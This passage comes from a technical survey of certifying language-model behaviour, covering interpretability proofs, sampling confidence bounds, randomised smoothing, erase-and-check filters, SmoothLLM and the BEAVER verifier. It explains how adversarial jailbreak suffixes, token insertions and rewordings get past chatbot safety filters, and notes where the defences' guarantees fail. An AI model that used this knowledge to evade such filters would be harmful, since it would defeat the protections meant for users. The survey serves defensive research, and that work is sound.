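where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\tau_l$ is the new error made in predicting that layer's activity from the features.

Under this formula, errors compound across layers. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1 of its own, the error bound after ten layers is about 102. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Part of $\tau_l$ comes from features that act on the same neuron, because a ReLU's response to two features together may differ from the sum of its responses to each. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. According to the paper, the bounds for complete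 models will probably still be vacuous.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the more basic question of whether the features describe the model at all. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used a neural network verifier to prove an upper bound on the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and the interpretable network that replaces it. The bound covers a region of vectors around each sentence, meant to represent its rewordings. Both the bound and the largest difference their attacks found grew in later layers, so the interpretable networks are less faithful there.

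At one layer, they retrained the stand-in with the verifier's bound in its objective, much as Jia and colleagues did with classifiers. The proved limit fell by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to remain among the most active throughout the region. The stand-in may not be the cause, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's own next-token prediction 21% of the time. The synonyms came from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee's results suggest many of them would not have fitted the sentence.

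These certificates cover only part of the path from text to features. Verifiers cannot yet track a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran altered sentences through it and built a region that encloses the resulting vectors. A rewording they did not try may produce a vector outside that region.

### Four properties a solver can check

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves exact statements about small circuits instead of bounds on accuracy. In one task, the model reads a text with an open quotation mark and must close it with the same kind, single or double. In the other, it must choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. The proofs compare only the scores of the two candidates, so they do not rule out that some other word scores higher than both.

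Let $d(C,x)$ be the candidate that circuit $C$ selects for prompt $x$ when the rest of the model contributes zero. $P$ is a short program that gives the right answer, and $D$ is a declared, finite set of prompts.

| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $\forall x\in D:\ d(C,x)=P(x)$ | The circuit agrees with the program on every prompt |
| Invariance | $\forall x,x'\in D:\ R(x,x')\Rightarrow d(C,x)=d(C,x')$ | Differences that $R$ declares irrelevant do not change the answer |
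| Edge necessity | $\forall e\in C\ \exists x\in D:\ d(C,x)\ne d(C\setminus e,x)$ | Deleting any connection $e$ changes at least one answer |
| Robustness | $\forall x\in D,\ \forall\eta:\ \lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\Rightarrow G(r(x)+\eta)=G(r(x))$ | Changing each coordinate of the circuit's final vector $r(x)$ by up to $\varepsilon$ does not change the answer $G$ reads from it |

Edge necessity does not guarantee that a circuit is as small as possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), a paper on finding circuits with provable guarantees in image classifiers, gives a toy example. Suppose a circuit computes whether $x_2+x_1+x_1$ is odd, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. Deleting any one term changes some answers, but deleting both copies of $x_1$ changes none.

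Somani uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver proves that the circuit and the program are equivalent by showing that no prompt makes them disagree. Such solvers work well when every operation is linear or made of a few linear pieces. Softmax, the products in attention, and normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation, don't meet this condition.

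Somani therefore replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and sets many attention weights to exactly zero. The model's activation function became LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero as ReLU does. Somani first replaced normalisation with a piecewise-linear version and later removed it. To avoid multiplying queries by keys, Somani also replaced some attention heads with short programs that select positions by simple rules about tokens and their order.

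The first tests used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 128 possible prompts for each task. One circuit used three connections to close quotation marks, and another used six connections to close brackets. The solver proved all four properties for both circuits. Trying all 128 prompts would have established equivalence, but not robustness, which covers infinitely many vectors.

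The robustness result depended on the training run. When Somani retrained the model with the piecewise-linear normalisation, the verifier returned "unknown" for half of the prompts, because small changes could move the vector from one linear piece to another. Without normalisation, this problem disappears, and the answer is safe exactly when its lead over the other candidate is greater than $\varepsilon\sum_i|u_i-v_i|$, where $u$ and $v$ are the weights that produce the two scores. If the lead is 3 and the sum is 150, the answer is safe for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.02.

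### A circuit built to be proved

Somani then moved to a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. Together, sparsemax, LeakyReLU and the removal of normalisation raised its loss on web text slightly, from 3.134 to 3.206.

Finding a small, exact circuit inside this model was difficult. Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and the next on 255 of 256. In a final attempt, a quotation circuit with 17 connections was wrong on one of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit got all 512 right, but it had 340 connections and kept all 144 heads, so it barely simplified the model. Both tasks amount to finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference must lie in how this model spreads the computation across its parts.

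Somani responded by building a circuit instead of searching for one. Somani replaced two of the attention heads used for quotation marks with programs, then trained the model further to restore its performance. The model recovered, but it gave the same answers with the programs removed. An audit showed that the model had another way to close quotations from the start. With both heads deleted, the original model still closed the quotation correctly in 1,256 of 1,280 prompts.

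In the final version, Somani froze every weight outside the program heads and trained only the weights that carry the programs' output. Because deleting the programs also deletes everything this training changed, the training cannot create a new path that bypasses them. One of the two programs was unnecessary. The finished circuit has three connections: from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, from that layer to one program head, and from that head to the scores.

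The verifier proved all four properties for this circuit on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Deleting any connection changed the answer for 640 prompts. Robustness held for $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the smallest certified radius was 0.0151.

These proofs apply to a circuit that Somani built for the purpose. They do not show that the original model closes quotation marks in this way. They also cover only the 1,280 prompts Somani used to construct and calibrate the circuit, and the solver found a prompt outside that set that the circuit gets wrong. The rest of the model remains unverified. The complete model was right on all 1,280 prompts when Somani ran it. Without either program head, the backup route still gives the right answer on 1,256 of them, so the model's success on most prompts does not depend on the mechanism in the proof.

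Somani also tried to verify explanations of a model without altering the model. A small ReLU network imitated a known circuit, and the solver compared a proposed program with the imitation. The program for quotation marks had matched every example used to choose it, but the solver found a three-symbol text on which it was wrong. The solver proved that the program for brackets agrees with the imitation on every text in a limited set.

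### Complete explanations lose priority

Compact proofs need nearly complete explanations, because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever is unexplained. Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer treat such explanations as their main goal. Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

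Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need to monitor what happens inside them and, after an incident, find out why a model behaved badly. A partial or approximate reading of the model's internal activity can help with both tasks, but it does little to shorten a proof. The safety work Anthropic now prioritizes may therefore produce few of the explanations that compact proofs require.

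Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are achievable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that networks may be easier to understand than people thought. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata had re-examined a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cars and cats. Such neurons had seemed to show that networks are too tangled to understand, but this one turned out to detect a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

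## Certificates from random sampling

Proofs about a model's weights have so far covered small networks or small parts of larger ones. Sampling works on models of any size, including those whose weights are secret, because it requires only running the model and judging its output. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) applies sampling to the question of whether a system understands a subject. An examiner would have to ask every question in the subject to be certain, but a random sample of questions can give high confidence.

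### How many clean samples are enough

Suppose a team draws $n$ prompts independently from a fixed distribution, runs the model on each and finds $k$ violations of some property. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the violation rates that are compatible with this result. Its upper end $p_u$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer violations would have a probability of only $\gamma/2$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_u^{\,i}(1-p_u)^{n-i}=\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

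The lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more violations would be equally unlikely. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

A safety team usually cares only about the upper end, so it can use all of $\gamma$ there. If the team finds no violations, the equation becomes $(1-p_u)^n=\gamma$. For 300 clean samples and 95% confidence,

$$p_u=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099,$$

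so the violation rate is below about 1%. (The two-sided interval gives 1.2%.) A single violation among the 300 samples would raise the one-sided limit to 1.6%.

With no violations in $n$ samples, the limit is always close to $3/n$. Bounding the rate at one in a million therefore takes about three million clean samples, which would take one machine 35 days at one second per sample. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

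These certificates depend on the samples being independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions are not 300 independent samples, and a team that changes the model after seeing a failure needs fresh samples for the new version. The samples must also come from the distribution of prompts the model will receive in use. If 5% of users' prompts are of a kind missing from the sampled distribution, and the model fails on all of them, a certified failure rate of 1% becomes almost 6% in use.

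### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about every variant of a single text, if the classifier itself is random. In randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for images, the system runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and outputs the most common label. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, adapted this to synonyms. For a text $X$ and a label $c$, their smoothed classifier has the score

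$$g(X,c)=\Pr\bigl(f(Z)=c\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the ordinary classifier and $Z$ is a copy of $X$ in which a random member of a word's perturbation set has replaced each word. These sets contain up to 100 words and are usually larger than the lists of synonyms an attacker may use.

The scores change little when someone swaps a synonym, because the random copies come from nearly the same pool. Suppose the perturbation sets of "good" and "great" each have 100 words, of which they share 90. Then 90% of the copies of a sentence with "good" can be matched with identical copies of the sentence with "great", and $f$ gives identical texts the same label. No score can differ by more than 0.10. If an attacker may replace several words, the overlaps multiply. With $o_i$ for the smallest overlap between the set of word $i$ and that of any of its synonyms, a score can change by at most

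$$q_X=1-\prod_i o_i.$$

An attack could lower the score of the top label $y$ by this amount and raise the score of the runner-up $y'$ by the same amount. The label is therefore safe if

$$g(X,y)-g(X,y')>2q_X.$$

For example, if two words in a text have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.90 and 0.95, then $q_X=0.145$. If the model labels 80% of the text's copies positive and 20% negative, the gap is 0.60, well above the required 0.29.

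Long texts need much larger overlaps. With twenty replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95, the required gap would be 1.28, which is impossible. Ye and colleagues solved this by building the perturbation sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain has no more than 100 words, every word in it gets the whole chain as its set, so the sets overlap completely and swapping these words doesn't affect the scores. For longer chains, which can link even "good" with "bad", each word gets only its 100 nearest neighbours.

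The maximum size of the sets trades accuracy against stability, as these results for a convolutional network on film reviews show.

| Largest set | Correct on unaltered reviews (%) | Certified correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Nobody can compute the scores exactly, so Ye and colleagues estimated them from 5,000 random copies of each text. To allow for sampling error at 99% confidence, the measured gap must exceed $2q_X$ by 0.046 when there are two labels. In the same tests, the two interval methods from 2019 certified 79.74% and 78.74%. On Amazon reviews with five labels, smoothing certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the better interval method.

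More importantly, the method also worked on BERT. BERT's accuracy on the film reviews fell from 91% to 20.1% under a synonym attack, but the smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Smoothing uses only the model's output labels, so its bounds do not loosen with depth as those of bound propagation do.

Smoothing takes 5,000 forward passes here, however, while an interval certificate takes about two. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of BERT on the original text. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same objection to smoothing generative models, which would take orders of magnitude more computation to run than the originals. Wang, Jin and colleagues, in *CluCERT*, have since reduced the computation for language models by extracting the core meaning of a text and substituting synonyms faster.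 They also discard noisy copies, which tightens the certified bounds. The certificate still doesn't cover added words or synonyms that are not on the list.

### Erase-and-check

Attacks on chatbots often change the meaning of a text or even make it unreadable. In one common attack, the attacker adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a request that the chatbot would normally refuse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence with a guarantee against such additions. The defence relies on a filter, a separate program that labels prompts as harmful or safe.

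In the simplest version, the filter examines the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the filter would flag a request by itself and an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end, one of the versions examined is the original request, so the system blocks the prompt whatever the added tokens are.

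The share of harmful prompts that the system blocks under attack is therefore at least the share that the filter catches without an attack, and the team could measure this lower bound without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the bound was 92% on the 520 harmful prompts of a benchmark. With a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that the team had trained for the purpose, it was 100% on 120 test prompts. By the Clopper–Pearson method, 120 successes out of 120 give a lower bound of 97.5% on the true rate, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the prompts are a random sample of the requests in question, which a benchmark is not.

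Attackers can also insert tokens elsewhere in the prompt, and guarding against this requires many more checks. For a received prompt of 20 tokens and a limit of six erased tokens, the filter needs 7 checks if the additions are at the end, 106 if they form one block anywhere, and 60,460 if they may be scattered. In the team's tests of scattered additions, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt with a limit of two tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six.

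Every extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system still passed about 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy dropped faster when the additions could be anywhere in the prompt.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random selection of the shortened prompts, which takes less compute. When DistilBERT classified only the full prompt, an automated attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful request past it. Checking 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of these attacks. But this method has no certificate, because the selection may leave out the prompt with exactly the added tokens removed.

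The certificate applies only when an attacker leaves the original request intact and adds at most $d$ tokens. It does not cover a user who rewrites the request in words the filter does not recognise.

### SmoothLLM and the fragility of attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to the chatbot itself. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes a percentage of the characters in each copy at random and runs the model on all of them. A judge program decides which replies are harmful, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority. The method works because changing 10% of the characters in one of the added strings that Robey and colleagues tested was often enough to make it useless.

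To obtain a certificate, they assume that an attack string is $k$-unstable, meaning that it works if fewer than $k$ of its characters change and fails if $k$ or more do. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the attack fails on one random copy, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Voting magnifies whatever advantage one side has. With ten copies, $\alpha=0.8$ gives a success rate of 99.4%, while $\alpha=0.4$ gives 37%.

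The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many of the random changes land in the attack string. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. If the system changes 10% of the characters, or 16, at least five land in the attack string about 99% of the time, so an attack with $k=5$ would almost always fail. But if $k$ were 20, the formula would give $\alpha=0$, because only 16 characters change.

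This makes the certificate much weaker than the one for synonyms, where Ye and colleagues can calculate the overlaps from word lists before anyone attacks. Here $k$ depends on the attack, which the defender has not seen. Robey and colleagues call the assumption simplifying.

In experiments, the defence worked well against the kind of attack it was designed for. One automated attack succeeded on 98% of prompts for the chatbot Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% when the defence used more than six copies and replaced characters at random. Against an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language, where a few typing errors matter less, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The altered characters also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning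 fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### When attacks weaken gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. They ran two kinds of attack, based on 500 malicious requests, against versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. The success rates declined gradually and did not reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the rate after $k$ random replacements was roughly

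$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

They therefore replaced the assumption with a new one, that an attack string is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable, meaning that it succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more of its characters have changed. In their example, an organisation accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$ and sets $k=6$, because the curve falls below 5% at $k=5.49$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough to stop at least 95% of such attacks. When the system instead changes one continuous stretch of characters, the fitted curve for Llama 2 levels off at about 4.3%, so no value of $k$ would achieve $\varepsilon=0.04$.

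The new assumption fits the measurements better, but the curve is an average over many attack strings, while the voting formula needs the success rate of the particular string in the prompt. Suppose 95% of strings fail on every altered copy and 5% succeed on every one. The average success rate is 5%, as the organisation requires, and with ten copies the formula gives a defence rate above 99.9%. But the 5% of strings that always succeed would get past the vote every time, however many copies the system makes.

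Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other models or attacks. They also assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence while it runs. An attacker who searches for sturdier strings would therefore invalidate the certificate.

### A defence trained on incomplete prompts

Training a model on altered prompts can reduce the harm that random changes do to its ordinary answers. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their system hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt but always keeps the instructions that the application adds. They trained the model to judge whether a request is safe from the remaining tokens, and the system combines its judgments across the copies by vote.

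With 70% of the tokens visible, they report that the success rate of an automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. (Another table in the same paper gives 67.9% at this setting for the exam that supposedly measures harmless performance, so these accuracy figures are hard to interpret.)

They also report certificates that cover 14.6 changed tokens on average, but their own proof does not support this. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies. A worst-case proof has to assume that it can reverse all of those votes, which is a majority, so it cannot certify even one change. If $\rho$ is the share of copies that contain none of the changed tokens, the proof derives the condition

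$$p_A-p_B>2-2\rho,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two labels. The theorem instead states the easier condition $p_A-p_B>1-2\rho$. Even that could certify at most seven changes with the 100,000 copies they used.

The correct condition can certify something only if each copy shows less than half of the tokens. With 10% visible, it allows at most six changes. At that setting, Cheng and colleagues measured an exam accuracy of 34.2%, about half of the model's score with 90% visible. The low attack rates are test results rather than certificates, though they may still be useful evidence about the attacks Cheng and colleagues tried.

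### Certificates over distributions of prompts

A team can avoid assumptions about how attacks work by using the Clopper–Pearson interval to certify an average over a declared distribution of prompts.

In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh certify how well models answer questions about supplied texts. They build the questions from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as drugs and diseases and whose links are relations such as "treats". A program picks a small connected part of the graph at random and turns it into a question with supporting text. To make the text more like real documents, the program adds distracting passages and replaces some names with synonyms. The certificate bounds the probability that the model correctly answers a random question of this kind.

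*Lumos* (2025) is a framework for describing such distributions as short programs. In one medical example, the program picks a drug, a disease the drug treats, and a disease for which doctors should not prescribe it. The model receives information about all three and must choose the drug from four options. If it answered 200 of 250 such questions correctly, the 95% interval for its true success rate would be about 74% to 85%.

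*Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* found in early results that comprehension in Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models improved with the number of parameters. In the later work, ordinary noise in the prompts exposed previously unknown weaknesses. These certificates cover questions that a program assembled from a graph, but a patient may describe a condition vaguely, leave out a relevant illness or ask about a drug that is missing from the graph.

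To test for bias, Chaudhary and colleagues put the same random prefix in front of each of their paired prompts about different demographic groups. They tried three distributions of prefixes: random tokens, mixtures of known manual attacks, and small random changes to the embeddings of such an attack, which require access to the model's internals. The two distributions based on known attacks easily brought out biased replies from leading models. Unlike comprehension, fairness did not improve consistently with model size, so the team suggested that the quality of the safety training may matter more.

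An average over random prefixes can reveal very little about the worst case. The distribution includes every possible prefix of a given length, and so every attack of that length, including undiscovered ones. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular prefix of 20 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-94}$, so a model could have an excellent certificate for this distribution and still fail every time someone uses one known attack. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their certificates as being about average behaviour because they do not draw the prefixes from provably worst-case attacks. Attackers do not choose prompts at random, so the certified rate does not limit how often they will succeed.

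### Removing doubtful claims

Sampling can also determine how cautious a system should be. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to make replies less specific until they are probably correct. The system splits a reply into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score and removes those at or below a cut-off. It finds the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers, called the calibration set.

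For each calibration reply, a person marks the false claims, and the system records the highest score among them. This is the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim from that reply. Suppose nine replies give the values

$$0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.35,\ 0.40,\ 0.55,\ 0.70,\ 0.90,$$

and the target is that 80% of filtered replies should contain no false claim. The system uses the eighth value, 0.70, as its cut-off. A new reply to a similar question has its own such value, and before anyone checks the reply, that value is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks among the nine. It has one of the lowest eight ranks with probability 80%, and in those cases the cut-off removes all the false claims. If the new reply says that a scientist was born in Vienna (score 0.95), studied physics (0.80) and won a prize in 1931 (0.45), the system deletes the prize.

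This works even with poor confidence scores, but the system then has to delete more. In the extreme case it deletes everything, which leaves no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, factual questions and mathematical reasoning. It could guarantee that 80% to 90% of replies were correct while keeping most of the original text. The guarantee is an average over questions, so replies about obscure people could be wrong much more often if replies about famous people are wrong less often.

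The argument about ranks requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested what happens when they are not. It set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and filtered replies from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of correct replies could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods were less affected, but they removed much more of the text.

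*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a related system, in which a model answers a question only if it states high enough confidence and otherwise passes the question on. The Clopper–Pearson method certifies a confidence threshold if the error rate among the answered questions is low enough. When the error limit was 20%, Qwen2.5-14B received a certificate on ARC, a set of school science questions. It answered 99.8% of the test questions and got 8.1% of those wrong. It also received a certificate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but answered only 43.6% of the test questions. When the limit was 10%, no model received a certificate on either set.

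The same experiments measured what happens when a threshold chosen on ARC for the 20% limit is used on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Certified on ARC | TruthfulQA questions answered (%) | Wrong among those answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | No | 99.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | No | 95.9 | 49.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | No | 14.4 | 50.6 |

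All five models exceeded the limit, including the two that had received certificates on ARC. A company that wants such a guarantee for its own service would have to calibrate the threshold on labelled questions from its own users, and repeat the calibration when those questions change.

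## Exact bounds on what a model will say to a prompt

A certificate from random sampling always has some chance of being wrong, because the sample may be unlucky. For a single prompt, a verifier can avoid this risk by calculating the exact probability of particular replies from the model's next-token probabilities instead of sampling. Adding up the probabilities of enough replies gives guaranteed limits on how often the model obeys a rule.

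### Adding up a tree of replies

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds a token, and each path ends in a complete reply. One forward pass at any point in the tree gives the probabilities of all the branches from there, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the complete reply.

Suppose a program has found one reply that passes the oracle, with probability 0.6, and another that fails it, with probability 0.3. It has not explored the remaining branch, which has probability 0.1. The model's probability of passing is 0.6 if every reply in that branch fails and 0.7 if every reply passes, so the true value lies in [0.6, 0.7].

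For a larger tree, let $A$ be the complete replies found so far that pass, $F$ the ones that fail, and $U$ the ends of the tree that are still unresolved. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of reaching $s$, the bounds are

$$P_{LB}=\sum_{s\in A}\mu(s),\qquad P_{UB}=\sum_{s\in A}\mu(s)+\sum_{s\in U}\mu(s)=1-\sum_{s\in F}\mu(s).$$

These bounds are sound because the probabilities of all replies that begin with a given unfinished text add up to exactly the probability of that text, and the bounds cover the extremes in which all of those replies pass or all fail. The argument assumes that the model eventually stops writing, which a length limit guarantees. A user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid result, and searching further never widens the interval.

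### Which branch to open next

Wadhwa and colleagues built a verifier called BEAVER on this idea, published in December 2025 and heavily revised in 2026. In their toy example, a model answers a request to list files by writing a shell command. The oracle rejects any command that deletes files (`rm`), changes permissions (`chmod`) or accesses the system's password file. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and `chmod` 0.05, and two other openings share the rest.

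BEAVER always opens the most probable unresolved point, so it starts with `ls`. It stops when no unresolved point has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, here 0.08. This takes eight forward passes and gives the interval [0.58, 0.91]. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of eight unresolved points, none above 0.06. A small tolerance therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow interval, because many small probabilities can add up.

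If a violation is permanent, meaning that nothing the model writes later can undo it, BEAVER can reject the text as soon as the violation appears, along with everything that might follow. In the example, rejecting `rm` and `chmod` this way saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

Opening the most probable unfinished text first is the fastest way to reach a given tolerance $\epsilon$. Any verifier has to open every unfinished text whose probability is above $\epsilon$, since otherwise that text, or an earlier part of it, would remain unresolved. A continuation is never more probable than the text it continues, so BEAVER's rule opens exactly these texts. The probabilities of different texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ texts of each length can have a probability above $\epsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.001 and replies of up to 32 tokens,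 BEAVER opens fewer than 32,000 texts in total.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tried two other rules, one that picks points at random in proportion to their probability and one that favours branches where violations have already been found. Both needed more forward passes, up to 2.4 times as many. They settled a few more prompts because they kept opening points below the tolerance, but the number of prompts found to be risky changed by at most two.

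Real vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most 500 branches at each point and drops the least probable ones. It counts the dropped probability as unresolved, which makes the interval slightly wider but keeps it sound.

### Three oracles and five models

The revised experiments cover three kinds of bad output.

- **Privacy.** The prompt gives five names with their e-mail addresses and asks for a sixth person's address. The reply fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the e-mails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, which are now public. Replies have at most 16 tokens.
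- **Insecure code.** The model continues a piece of C or C++ code that stops just before a line known to be insecure. The reply fails if it matches one of 64 patterns from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark. Replies have at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke abuse. The reply fails if Detoxify, a small classifier, gives it or any beginning of it a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Replies have at most 32 tokens.

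Each request came with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that pressed the model to misbehave. The team drew 300 such prompts for each task and ran them on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability of passing was below 0.9, safe if the lower bound was above 0.9, and open otherwise. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

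| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model can still break the rule almost one time in ten on a "safe" prompt, so the label "risky" is more informative. On the toxicity prompts, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama wrote text that Detoxify flags at least 61% to 76% of the time on average. Larger models were not safer. The largest model had the most risky prompts for code, and the smallest had the fewest for toxicity.

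BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds on privacy. Running 32 prompts at once, it finished a whole task in less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two processors for Llama). On toxicity, running Detoxify took most of the time, because BEAVER has to classify every fragment in the tree.

### The comparison with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete replies at random. The sampling verifier adds each new reply's probability to the lower bound or subtracts it from the upper one. These bounds are also certain, but repeated replies don't tighten them. With the same limit on forward passes, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code. On privacy, the two found almost the same prompts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes.

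The large gain on toxicity probably comes from the variety of toxic replies. A single sampled insult may have a probability of one in a million, so subtracting that probability barely lowers the upper bound. BEAVER can reject a fragment at the first offensive word and subtract the probability of every reply that begins with that fragment. For Gemma, the average upper bound was 0.32 with BEAVER and 0.95 with sampling.

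But both methods in this comparison give certain bounds. Someone willing to accept 95% confidence could instead sample replies and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, which for very risky prompts takes about as much computation as BEAVER. If 10 of 20 sampled replies are toxic, the true rate is above 27% with 95% confidence, far beyond the 10% threshold for a risky prompt. Sampling 20 replies of 32 tokens takes at most 640 forward passes, and BEAVER averaged 595 on Gemma.

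Ordinary sampling is also better at showing that violations are rare. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance to 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B on code, BEAVER used about 6,100 passes per prompt, and the average interval was still 15 percentage points wide. The same number of passes would generate about 190 sampled replies. If none of them broke the rule, we could be 95% confident that the violation rate was below 1.6%.

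Guaranteed bounds are most useful when there are many prompts. With separate 95% intervals for 300 prompts, up to 15 might be expected to miss the true rate, and nobody would know which ones. BEAVER's intervals avoid this problem, but they are only as exact as the model's output probabilities. Two runs of the same verification put 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in different categories because the software running the model computed slightly different probabilities each time.

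The first version of the paper also used the bounds to compare models on mathematics. The models answered 100 word problems with formulas, and a solver checked whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one. With at most 100 forward passes per problem, the average probability of a correct answer was between 43.5% and 45.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, and between 40.4% and 42.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Llama is therefore certainly better on these problems. Wadhwa and colleagues also rank Llama above Qwen2.5-14B, but that model's interval, 39.5% to 43.9%, overlaps Llama's, so the bounds do not show which is better.

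### From one prompt to many contexts

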